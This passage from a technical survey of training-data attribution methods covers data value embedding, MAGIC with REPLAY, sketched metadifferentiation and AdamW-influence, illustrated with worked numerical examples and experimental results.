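A run with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch shows the recurrence at work. The steps are A, B and C, and the pass starts with C. W has no off-diagonal entries in this case:

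| Step | Gradient | Diagonal of I − W | Embedding | Score for test gradient (1, −1) | Score for test gradient (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | (0, 0.1) | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | (2, 0) | 1, 0.9 | (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |
| A | (1, 1) | 0.6, 0.9 | (0.06, 0.09) | −0.03 | 0.09 |

If nothing had followed step A, its embedding would be (0.1, 0.1). Step B removes 40% of the first entry, and step C removes 10% of the second. Both columns of scores come from the same embeddings, without a second pass for the second test gradient, because W, unlike the vector u in ordinary backward accumulation, contains no test gradient.

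Written out in full, the recurrence sets an example's embedding equal to its own gradient times the learning rate, minus a weighted sum of the embeddings of all later examples. The weights are proportional to the inner products between the example's gradient and theirs, so later examples with similar gradients reduce its effect the most. Wang and colleagues imagine an early text about quantum computing, which keeps much of its effect if few later texts cover the subject but loses most of it if many do.

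### Shrinking the matrix

For a model with 410 million parameters, W would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries and take up roughly 0.7 exabytes. Storing a full gradient for every training example would also be impractical.

The layer structure that EK-FAC uses helps with both problems. For a single input, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's activations and its output gradients. An ordinary backward pass over the batch already computes both vectors for every example, so the program doesn't have to process the examples one at a time. For a layer with a million weights, the two vectors may contain only 2,000 numbers. (Text reduces this saving, because each token has its own pair of vectors. For long sequences, the full gradient can take less space than all the pairs.)

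Wang and colleagues then compress the two vectors by random projection, which multiplies a long vector by a fixed random matrix to get a short one. Random projection roughly preserves inner products, and the recurrence depends on gradients only through their inner products. Projecting each vector to 32 numbers gives a projected gradient of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers, the size they used for each layer. Yang and colleagues also use random projection in their method for reordered batches.

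Finally, the program keeps a separate W for each layer and ignores interactions between layers. With 1,024 numbers per layer, each matrix has about a million entries and takes up 4 megabytes.

Wang and colleagues measured the costs on one A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The model was Pythia-410M, from a family of openly released language models, and the training data were 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. They compared their method with LoGRA, an efficient implementation of the influence function that also uses random projection:

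| | LoGRA | Data value embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 170 GB | 171 GB |
| Peak memory | 63.6 GB | 64.6 GB during training, 0.84 GB afterwards |
| Training examples processed per second | 41.6 | 667.5 |

Data value embedding's sixteenfold speed advantage over LoGRA depends on having saved the projected gradients during training. LoGRA has to compute a new gradient for every training example at the final parameters, which takes about as long as an epoch of training. Data value embedding uses gradients that Wang and colleagues write to disk in the background during the original run. Someone who has only the finished model and a few checkpoints loses this advantage. For that case, Wang and colleagues suggest computing gradients at the checkpoints and treating each interval between them as a single update, which also loses most of the information about individual steps.

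Disk use grows in proportion to the number of examples, so a single pass over the whole Pile would need about 17 terabytes at this level of compression. The backward pass also takes longer for longer runs, but several machines can share the work, each processing one segment of the run and saving its embeddings and Jacobian product. Multiplying an embedding by the products of the later segments carries it to the end of training. Stopping the multiplication early gives the example's effect on an intermediate checkpoint.

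Nobody has proved how much accuracy is lost through projection. An embedding is a difference between vectors that may nearly cancel, so a small error in each could produce a large error in the result. Wang and colleagues checked how much the scores for GPT-2 changed with the amount of compression and found them more stable than LoGRA's. However, their reference scores were also projected, to 4,096 numbers per layer, because computing scores without projection was infeasible. Tan and colleagues consider the accuracy loss from projection non-negligible.

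### Tests against retraining

To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues trained small networks with plain SGD on a tenth of MNIST, then retrained them leaving out one image at a time, for 100 randomly chosen images. They left the image out of either the last epoch or every epoch. For a network with two convolutional layers, trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.818 when the image was left out of the last epoch and 0.682 when it was left out of all ten. The all-epoch estimate adds up the embeddings from each epoch, as SGD-influence does, so it has the same error for repeated examples. It also has to follow changes over more training steps.

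The estimates also correlated strongly with retraining for a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, after both 3 and 10 epochs. The influence function's estimates correlated very weakly after 3 epochs and almost not at all after 10. These tests used full gradients. Even for a network this small, a single W for all the weights would have about ten billion entries.

The tests support the recurrence and the outer-product approximation for small networks trained with SGD. They do not cover the language-model experiments' conditions, which combined heavy projection with AdamW. When Deng and colleagues continued training GPT-2 with AdamW, this method's estimates had rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.48 with retraining results. The single-epoch test covers only the last tenth of a ten-epoch run, where changes have little time to grow or fade.

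Data value embedding has had mixed results in selecting training data. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them mislabelled, and trained a network on the 20% that each method rated most valuable. Test accuracy was 39.1% with data value embedding, 35.0% with a random 20% and 32.0% with the influence function. Tan and colleagues, whose own method did better, found a smaller benefit when they selected 60% of 12 million captioned images. A model trained on the data value embedding selection classified images with 30.5% accuracy, compared with 29.0% for a random selection and 34.5% for one based on TracIn, which has no Jacobian product.

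Wang and colleagues also prove an error bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps T, unlike Hara and colleagues' bound for the non-convex case. They assume that the learning rate at step t is C/√(Tt) for a constant C, and that the curvature falls in proportion to 1/√t. The learning rates then add up to at most 2C however long training lasts, so a longer run can't move the parameters any further. Under the same assumptions, the estimated effect of one example shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T while the bound stays the same, so for long runs the bound is larger than the effect itself.

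### Which phases leave the most lasting effect

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to estimate which parts of training most affect the final model. For each batch in the Pythia-410M run, they averaged the estimated effects of its examples on the final validation loss and divided by the learning rate at that step. The scores were very high briefly at the start, fell and stayed low through the early and middle part of training, and then rose gradually until the end.

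Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by the size of the gradients, which are large for roughly the first 2,000 steps and then shrink quickly. The earliest examples therefore start with large embeddings, and the small gradients that follow remove only part of them. After that, gradients decline slowly, so examples from different steps start with similar embeddings, and the earlier ones lose more because more training follows them. The same three phases appeared when they trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1% of the Pile, and on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103 for three epochs.

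The late rise did not appear when Wang and colleagues continued training the published GPT-2 on the Pile. It did appear when they continued training on WikiText-103 for three epochs, and they attribute it to overfitting on a small dataset.

The scores are divided by the learning rate, so the early peak doesn't necessarily mean that skipping an early step would have a large effect. In these runs the learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 2,000 steps and then decayed. If the rise was linear, the learning rate at step 20 was 1% of its maximum, and skipping that step would have a hundredth of the effect of skipping a step with the same score at the maximum learning rate. The late rise in the scores likewise overstates any rise in the effect of skipping a step, because the learning rate was falling at the time. The SGD formula may also exaggerate the early peak, because AdamW rescales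 each update and the runs clipped large gradients, so large early gradients didn't produce proportionally large updates.

Wang and colleagues supported the finding with an experiment on data selection. At each step, they drew twice as many examples as they needed and kept the half whose gradients were most closely aligned with the gradient of a validation batch. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout. Selecting only in the short early phase gave about half of that improvement.

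This is good evidence that selecting data in the middle of training added little in that run. The reported savings are less clear. Wang and colleagues state that selecting only early and late cut the extra computation more than fivefold, which would require the run to end before step 22,500. The first 2,000 steps would then be about 9% of training, but they report that the early phase was under 4%.

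An average over validation data can also hide changes in which training examples matter. In the three-epoch GPT-2 run on WikiText-103, Wang and colleagues used a copy of a training text about a military video game as the test example. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war had the highest score, because the matching text had appeared during the low phase and later training had reduced its effect. After the second and third epochs, the matching text had the highest score.

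### Influence that changes sign

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example can help at one stage of training and harm at another. They trained a small two-layer linear network to list the features of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. At first, training on the dog improved the network's predictions for the sparrow, because both are animals. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse.

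To test the timing, Lee and colleagues left the dog out for 100 epochs at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Leaving it out around epoch 3,000 harmed predictions for the cat most, while leaving it out around epoch 6,000 improved them most. Lee and colleagues measured the difference in loss during those 100 epochs, so the experiment shows when the dog has the strongest immediate effect. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect that remains at the end of training.

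Lee and colleagues found similar changes in language models from the Pythia family. They measured influence by making small random changes to the parameters of a checkpoint and recording whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. For tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text, this influence began to change around step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. The timing matches earlier findings on when Pythia models learn to copy such patterns. In a separate experiment, giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the development of this ability more when it was done just as the ability began to form than when it was done earlier.

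These results are compatible with a long phase of low average influence, because a batch can strongly affect one ability while barely changing the average loss. Lee and colleagues also warn that when a method sums an example's effects over training, helpful effects at one stage may cancel harmful ones at another. A single embedding avoids this because it describes one use of the example, but a sum of embeddings over several epochs does not.

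### Progress towards the final parameters

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, place the peak in the middle of training. They studied 18 training configurations of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 154 saved checkpoints for each. Their score for a batch is the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance to the final parameters:

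‖θ_T − θₜ‖² − ‖θ_T − θₜ₊₁‖²

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. In the last part of training, 8–10% of examples had negative scores, which means their updates pointed away from where the model ended up.

This score measures something different from TSLOO, because it doesn't account for how later steps would have changed if the update had been missing. In the quadratic three-step run, step A scores higher than step C (0.128 versus 0.030), but skipping A would move the final parameter less than skipping C (0.048 versus 0.172). A peak at step 40,000 is therefore not evidence against a phase in which the lasting effect of training data is low.

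Nishida and colleagues also found that literary texts scored relatively high early in training, while scientific and technical texts did so later. This pattern was broadly consistent across model sizes and random seeds. But it did not consistently appear when they scored the same examples as TracIn does, by how well the examples' gradients matched those of a validation set from one subject.

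## MAGIC: exact derivatives through the training of billion-parameter models

SOURCE and data value embedding replace the Hessian with an approximation that leaves out negative curvature. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative of the final loss exactly, apart from rounding errors. It uses REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues that goes back through every training step while storing only a few checkpoints. However, each test question needs its own pass back through training, and many standard training routines need changes before their derivatives are useful.

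### The derivative as a sum over steps

MAGIC multiplies each training example's loss by a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the reference run and 0 in a run without the example. If f(w) is the test loss after training with weights w, MAGIC predicts it with a first-order Taylor expansion around the reference run:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) · ∂f/∂wᵢ

The estimated effect of removing a set of examples is therefore minus the sum of their derivatives. Ilyas and Engstrom call these derivatives the exact influence function. Unlike Koh and Liang's formula, they don't require training to have converged.

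Each update turns one optimizer state into the next, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w). An example's weight can affect the final loss through any update that uses the example, so the chain rule gives one term per step:

∂f/∂w = Σ (∂f/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ(sₜ, w)/∂w), with the sum over the steps t = 0 to T − 1

The first factor is the sensitivity of the final loss to the state just after step t. The second is the direct effect of the weights on that state. To calculate the sum, the program carries a vector Δ backward through training. Δ does the same job as u in SGD-influence, but has an entry for every number in the optimizer state, including Adam's running averages. It starts as the gradient of the test loss at the final state. At each step t, the program does the following:

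1. It loads the state sₜ and the batch.
2. It recomputes the update and takes the inner product of the new state with Δ, treating Δ as a constant.
3. It differentiates this inner product with respect to the weights and adds the result to a running total.
4. It differentiates the same inner product with respect to sₜ, which gives the Δ for the step before.

For plain SGD, the last operation gives (I − ηH)Δ. Automatic differentiation performs it for any differentiable optimizer, so there is no need to derive the step Jacobian by hand or approximate the Hessian.

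For example, step A of the quadratic three-step run has the update h = θ − 0.1w(θ − 1), where θ is 0, and Δ just after the step is −0.1498. The derivative of h with respect to w is 0.1, and multiplying it by Δ gives a term of −0.0150. Removing A changes its weight by −1, so the estimated effect is +0.0150, the same as in the earlier backward pass.

For plain SGD, the whole sum equals the SGD-influence estimate. MAGIC adds support for other optimizers and a way to store far fewer states. It also considers whether the training routine suits a linear estimate.

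### How REPLAY recovers the states

In the earlier example of a billion-parameter model trained with Adam for 100,000 steps, storing every optimizer state for the backward pass would take 1.2 petabytes. Saving every second state and recomputing each missing one from the state before it would halve the storage but add half a training run of computation. REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly.

The program divides training into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment from its saved state and divides it into k smaller segments in the same way. It repeats this until a segment is short enough to store all its states. It differentiates through those states, deletes them and moves to the segment before.

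Take a run of eight steps, with states s₀ to s₈, and k = 3. REPLAY's schedule is as follows:

| Stage | Training steps run | States in storage | States used, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From s₀ to s₈ (8 steps) | s₀, s₃, s₆, s₇, s₈ | s₈, s₇, s₆ |
| 2 | From s₃ to s₅ (2 steps) | s₀, s₃, s₄, s₅ | s₅, s₄, s₃ |
| 3 | From s₀ to s₂ (2 steps) | s₀, s₁, s₂ | s₂, s₁, s₀ |

The program runs 12 training steps instead of 8 and never stores more than five of the nine states. The saving is much greater for long runs. In general, storage grows in proportion to k·log_k(T), and the program runs training up to 1 + log_k(T) times. The constant k sets the balance between the two. For the billion-parameter model, with 12 GB per state, the same schedule gives roughly these figures:

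| Segments per division (k) | States stored at once | Storage | Training runs, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 0.55 TB | 4.5 |
| 316 | 631 | 7.6 TB | 2 |
| Every state saved | 100,000 | 1,200 TB | 1 |

These figures leave out the differentiation, which requires a backward pass over a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. Their program also has to use 32-bit arithmetic, and the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training had no equivalent for this kind of calculation in 2025. Ilyas and Engstrom say that computing one metagradient takes three to five times as long as training the model in practice.

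REPLAY works only if training is deterministic. In the schedule above, the second stage must produce the same s₄ as the first. If it drew a different batch or cropped an image differently, REPLAY would compute derivatives at parameters that the reference run never reached, and the factors in the product would no longer all come from the same run. The data order, any random changes to the data and every other random choice must therefore stay fixed.

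Maclaurin and colleagues' reversible training would avoid the reruns, but Engstrom and colleagues didn't use it because it restricts the choice of optimizer and needs a number format that large-scale training doesn't support.

### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative predicts the effect of a real change only if the test loss changes nearly linearly with the weights given to training examples. If raising an example's weight by 0.1 changes the loss by 0.01, raising it by 0.2 should change the loss by about 0.02. In many standard training routines, the loss instead changes erratically as the weight changes. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no method that adds up a fixed score for each example can predict the results of such a routine well, however it calculates the scores.

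Engstrom and colleagues devised a test for this property, which they call metasmoothness. It takes three training runs and no metagradients. One chooses a random direction in which to alter the training setup, then trains once with no alteration, once with a small one and once with an alteration twice as large. For each parameter of the final network, one checks whether the second half of the alteration moved it in the same direction as the first half. Agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1. The score is the average over all parameters, each weighted by the distance between its values in the first and third runs. For example, with three parameters:

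| Parameter | Change in first half | Change in second half | Agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +1 | 0.4 |

The score is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The weighting makes this a lenient test. A parameter that moves by 0.2 and then all the way back has a weight of zero, even though a linear estimate would get it badly wrong. The test also ignores the sizes of the two changes. Even so, in experiments with ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues found that the higher a routine's score, the more its metagradients helped them change the validation loss in the direction they wanted. The alteration in these experiments was random noise added to the pixels of 1,000 training images.

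They found several changes that make training smoother:

- Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, works better before the nonlinear activation function than after it.
- Scaling down the network's final outputs helps. In one experiment they divided the outputs by about ten.
- Wider layers help.
- Average pooling, which summarises neighbouring values by their mean, can replace max pooling, which keeps only the largest and can switch abruptly from one value to another.
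- In Adam, a small constant can go inside the square root that divides each update.

Adam divides by the square root of the averaged squared gradient, and the last change adds a small constant inside that root. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so without the constant, a parameter whose gradients have been close to zero can make the metagradient explode. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the slope can't exceed 500. Adam's usual constant sits outside the root, so it doesn't limit the slope. The new constant needs tuning, as do the learning rate and its schedule. In tests on language models, Engstrom and colleagues found that much too large a constant also made training less smooth.

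Making the network smooth lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly. Trained on 40,000 images, the smooth network reached 92.4% and a standard one 92.8%. Metagradients from the smooth network also partly applied to the standard one. When the researchers used them to alter 1,000 training images to do as much damage as possible, accuracy fell to 78% for the smooth network and 82.6% for the standard one.

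The cost can be much higher for other models. When Lee and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter language model on arithmetic, it solved 189 of 200 test problems. With stronger damping in the optimizer, it solved none. (The damping was meant to stop the metagradient overflowing, which it did over the full run of 30,518 steps.)

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler remedy, training for a few hundred steps in the usual way and treating the result as the starting point. They found this enough to make the rest of training smooth. But the derivative then covers only the later steps, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of skipping an early step such as step 200.

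### Predicting the removal of random groups

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three tasks:

| Model | Training data | Training | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | From scratch, 12 epochs | 50 images |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 4,608 passages from Wikipedia | Fine-tuning, 4 epochs | 50 passages |
| Gemma-2B, 2 billion parameters | About 270,000 instructions with answers | Fine-tuning with LoRA | 32 multiple-choice questions |

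For each task, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and compared the actual test losses with the predictions of MAGIC and two existing methods, TRAK and an influence function with EK-FAC. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's average rank correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, where the better of the two existing methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those of the other two were off by orders of magnitude.

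The Gemma-2B result is less impressive in scale than the model's size suggests, because the experiment used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The derivative goes through a two-billion-parameter network at each step, but only the added parameters change from one state to the next. The experiments that trained every parameter used far smaller networks.

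The comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC also favours MAGIC, because the test measured the effect on one particular training run, while those methods estimate the effect on the average run. The results don't show how well one MAGIC calculation would predict the average over new seeds. To estimate that average, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds, which multiplies the computation.

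MAGIC's accuracy is also far above the tau of 0.45 that Hara and colleagues found for two of their three small networks, even though both methods calculate the same derivative for plain SGD. Much of the gap probably comes from MAGIC's smoother training, since Hara and colleagues used ReLU units. The rest may come from the test, because they ranked single examples, whose effects are much smaller than those of random groups.

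### Larger removals

MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. The derivative describes training with all the examples present, and removing many of them changes the later updates in ways the linear estimate omits.

In the earlier model with one parameter and four examples, this error made the estimated long-run effect of dropping example z 25% too small. If z were one of 100 examples, and the other 99 pulled the parameter towards 0, the true effect would be −0.01 and the estimate −0.0099, an error of 1%. In this model, the relative error equals the fraction of the data removed.

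The decline depends greatly on the task. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with their own models and 300 retrained networks per run. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5%. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, it was 0.995 and 0.996, so there was no decline. The ResNet-9 trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, while the language model was fine-tuned for only 256, with a peak learning rate less than a hundredth of the one used in its pretraining. Such gentle fine-tuning probably moves the parameters so little that the response stays almost linear.

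### What MAGIC calculates for a single update

All these experiments removed groups of examples from an entire run, not from a single update. In Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 test, removing 1% of the images took about ten from each batch of 1,000, which slightly changed all 600 updates.

MAGIC does calculate an estimate for each update along the way. The term for step t in the chain-rule sum is the derivative with respect to an example's weight in that step alone, so keeping the terms separate would give an estimate of TSLOO for every example at every step. The Taylor expansion should work well for such a small change. But Ilyas and Engstrom tested only the totals, where errors in the separate terms could cancel, so a correlation of 0.96 for the total doesn't establish that each term is accurate.

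Engstrom and colleagues used a derivative for a single step to select training data. They gave every candidate example an extra weight, set to zero, that applied only at one chosen step. The metagradient estimated how the final loss would change if that step had included a little more of each example. Because the extra weights have no effect before the chosen step, the backward pass can stop there. To select data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they chose step 2,800 of 3,125. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, they chose a step 150 steps before the end.

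They then added copies of examples that the metagradient rated as helpful, removed copies of harmful ones, retrained and repeated the process. In a public competition to select data for CLIP, their improvement over the previous best entry was about as large as that entry's improvement over unfiltered data. For Gemma-2B, the gains over training on all the data were small:

| Training data | MMLU, a test of knowledge | BBH, a test of reasoning |
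|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Selected by LESS, an earlier method | 41.8% | 35.2% |
| Selected with metagradients | 42.5% | 36.7% |

This procedure assumes that an example's effect at one late step is a reasonable guide to its effect throughout training. The results suggest that this holds often enough to improve a dataset. They are weaker evidence about the size of any one effect, because the procedure uses only the sign of each derivative and corrects its mistakes as it runs.

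### Many questions from a few passes

MAGIC's main limitation is that each test question requires its own pass back through training. For a single question on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and the other methods were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of questions, while theirs hardly grows. Each question takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 500 questions would take as much as training it 1,500 to 2,500 times.

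Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by combining questions. The answers form the influence matrix, which has a row for each question and a column for each training example. MAGIC calculates a row by starting the backward pass from that question's gradient. Because differentiation is linear, starting from a weighted sum of several questions' gradients gives the same weighted sum of their rows.

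A few combinations can't determine every row, so Chen and colleagues estimate each row by its projection, the nearest vector they can build from the measured combinations. Suppose there are two training examples, a question's true row is (3, −4), and the only measurement so far points in the direction (1, 0). The estimate is then (3, 0).

The projection requires the inner product of each unknown row with each measurement. Forward accumulation gives these inner products without computing the rows themselves. It treats the measurement as a small change to the example weights and carries that change through training to the final parameters. The inner product of the resulting parameter change with each question's gradient is the required value. One forward pass does this for all the questions, so each backward pass needs only one additional forward pass.

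Chen and colleagues offer two methods for choosing which combinations to measure. MAGE is designed to reproduce the influence matrix as a whole, and uses the combinations that capture the most variation among the questions' gradients. SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS, and gives more weight to questions whose estimated rows are short. The two goals differ because the rows have very different lengths. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the longest row was hundreds of millions of times as long as the shortest, and a quarter of the questions accounted for 99.2% of the sum of squares. With 500 passes, MAGE's error was 0.45% for the whole matrix but averaged 45% per question.

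With 500 questions and 1% of the data removed, the LDS results were as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | Stories, 50 passes | Stories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rows for some questions, projections for the rest | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

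MAGIC scored 0.91 and 0.995 on the same tasks with 500 passes. SPELL makes better use of a limited number of passes than the alternatives, but it loses about half of MAGIC's accuracy with a fifth of the passes and more than 60% with a tenth. SPELL also needs additional forward passes, so the true saving is smaller than the reduction in backward passes.

Choosing the combinations better would not help much. Chen and colleagues also calculated the projection that best captures the rows when all questions are weighted equally, which requires already having the full matrix. With 100 passes, it scored 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on the stories. Most of the lost accuracy comes from having too few measurements to describe 500 different rows.

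### Choosing which robot demonstrations to collect

Some applications avoid this problem because they need only the effect of each example on one quantity, such as an average loss. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC this way to decide which demonstrations to collect for a robot that learns by imitation. They had a few demonstrations from the place where the robot would work, such as a particular kitchen, and could collect more only in other rooms.

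A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposed tasks to demonstrate in the other rooms. Dass and colleagues trained the robot on a first set of demonstrations, then used MAGIC to estimate the effect of each one on the robot's average loss for the target task. They averaged these estimates for each proposed task, collected another batch of demonstrations for the most helpful task and trained again. They did this for 20 rounds with a real robot and 30 in simulation. Occasionally, they gave the vision-language model the ranking of tasks and it proposed new ones.

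When the vision-language model was free to propose any task, this procedure improved the real robot's average success by about 25% compared with dividing the demonstrations evenly among the proposed tasks. It also did better on average than two experienced roboticists who planned the collection themselves. Each of these real-world results comes from only 20 attempts per task.

The loss is an imperfect substitute for success at the task. Dass and colleagues compared datasets collected by different methods in simulation, to see whether those with higher MAGIC scores produced more successful robots. The rank correlation between score and success rate was 0.75 and 0.78 for two tasks but −0.23 for a third, where the success rates differed little between datasets.

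## AdamW-influence: accounting for momentum and adaptive step sizes

Data value embedding can score training examples for any number of test questions after one backward pass, but it assumes that training used plain SGD. MAGIC can differentiate through AdamW but requires a separate pass for each question. Deng and colleagues propose AdamW-influence, which extends the single-pass approach to AdamW and estimates TSLOO, the effect of dropping one example from one update.

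### How AdamW uses a gradient

AdamW's running averages of gradients and of squared gradients are known as the first moment, m, and the second moment, v. With gₜ as the gradient of batch t, each step does the following:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)θₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here m̂ₜ is mₜ divided by 1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹, and v̂ₜ is vₜ divided by 1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹. These divisions, called bias corrections, matter mainly early in training, because both averages start at zero. The constant λ sets the weight decay, and ε prevents division by zero. All operations apply to each parameter separately.

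SGD uses each gradient once, whereas AdamW keeps using it through two moving averages, the first and second moments. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (Guo, 2026) calculates how long this lasts for the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. A gradient's weight falls to about 37% of its initial value after 9.5 steps in the first moment and after 999.5 steps in the second.

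Most of a gradient's effect on the parameters therefore arrives after its own step. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, treated the second moment as fixed and calculated how much of the effect arrives through the first moment within a 16-step window. By the end of the window, the gradient from the first step has had 81.5% of its full effect and the gradient from the last step only 10%. The SGD formula counts the whole effect immediately, so it overstates the influence of examples near the end of training relative to earlier ones.

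AdamW's update is also not linear in the gradient. At the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so each parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Dropping an example that supplies half the gradient would barely change that update, but it would change both moving averages and therefore later updates.

### Following a change through the optimizer

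Suppose the counterfactual run drops example z from step k. Deng and colleagues start with the resulting change in the batch gradient, δgₖ = −∇ℓ(z, θₖ)/|Bₖ|, and differentiate each line of the AdamW update:

δmₖ = (1 − β₁) δgₖ

δvₖ = 2(1 − β₂) gₖ δgₖ

δθₖ₊₁ = −ηₖ (Dₖ δm̂ₖ − Sₖ δv̂ₖ)

The 2gₖ comes from differentiating the square. D and S are the sensitivities of the update to the two moments:

D = 1 / (√v̂ + ε)

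S = m̂ / (2√v̂ (√v̂ + ε)²)

The minus sign before S reflects the division by √v̂, since a smaller second moment means a larger step. (The paper's combined formula for δθₖ₊₁ omits the factors 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂, but its algorithm includes them.)

Weight decay doesn't appear in δθₖ₊₁, because both runs have the same parameters before step k. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) makes the related point that adding weight decay doesn't change the ranking of candidate examples by one-step score.

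From step k + 1 onwards, the gradient changes only because the parameters do, by Hₜδθₜ to first order, and the three changes develop together:

δmₜ = β₁δmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Hₜδθₜ

δvₜ = β₂δvₜ₋₁ + 2(1 − β₂)gₜHₜδθₜ

δθₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)δθₜ − ηₜ(Dₜδm̂ₜ − Sₜδv̂ₜ)

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives the step Jacobian. Without the bias corrections, its nine blocks are as follows, with G standing for the diagonal matrix of the batch gradient:

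| | From a change in θ | From a change in m | From a change in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| To θ | (1 − ηλ)I − η(1 − β₁)DH + 2η(1 − β₂)SGH | −ηβ₁D | ηβ₂S |
| To m | (1 − β₁)H | β₁I | 0 |
| To v | 2(1 − β₂)GH | 0 | β₂I |

Liu and Li derive the same matrix separately. When β₁, β₂, λ and S are zero and D is the identity, the top-left block becomes I − ηH, the step Jacobian for plain SGD.

To estimate the effect of skipping the whole update, one could start the same recurrence from the changes that restore θ, m and v to their values before the step.

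### One parameter over two steps

Consider one parameter late in training, when the bias corrections are negligible. The learning rate is 0.1, β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.99, and there is no weight decay. Before the first step, the momentum estimate m is 1 and the second-moment estimate v is 4. In the reference run, both batches have a gradient of 2, so v stays at 4 while m rises to 1.1 and then 1.19. The second batch's loss has a curvature of 4.

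The counterfactual run drops an example that contributes 1 to the first batch's gradient, so δg is −1. The estimated changes after the first step are:

δm = 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

δv = 2 × 0.01 × 2 × (−1) = −0.04

δθ = −0.1 × [−0.1/2 − (1.1/16) × (−0.04)] = +0.0047

At the second step, the gradient changes by 4 × 0.0047, or 0.0189, and the recurrence gives:

δm = 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.0189 = −0.0881

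δv = 0.99 × (−0.04) + 2 × 0.01 × 2 × 0.0189 = −0.0388

δθ = 0.0047 − 0.1 × [−0.0881/2 − (1.19/16) × (−0.0388)] = +0.0088

Running AdamW both ways gives the true changes:

| Change in | Estimate, step 1 | True, step 1 | Estimate, step 2 | True, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | +0.0047 | +0.0048 | +0.0088 | +0.0090 |
| m | −0.1000 | −0.1000 | −0.0881 | −0.0881 |
| v | −0.0400 | −0.0300 | −0.0388 | −0.0289 |

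The change in the parameter nearly doubles at the second step, even though both runs use the same batch there, because the dropped gradient is still missing from the first moment. The SGD formula would predict a change of 0.1 that shrinks to 0.06. This prediction is too large by a factor of nearly seven and trends in the wrong direction.

The largest relative error is in v. The true change in g² is 1² − 2² = −3, but the linear estimate is −4 because it omits the square of the change. The first moment, m, has no such error at the step where the example is missing, because it is linear in the gradient.

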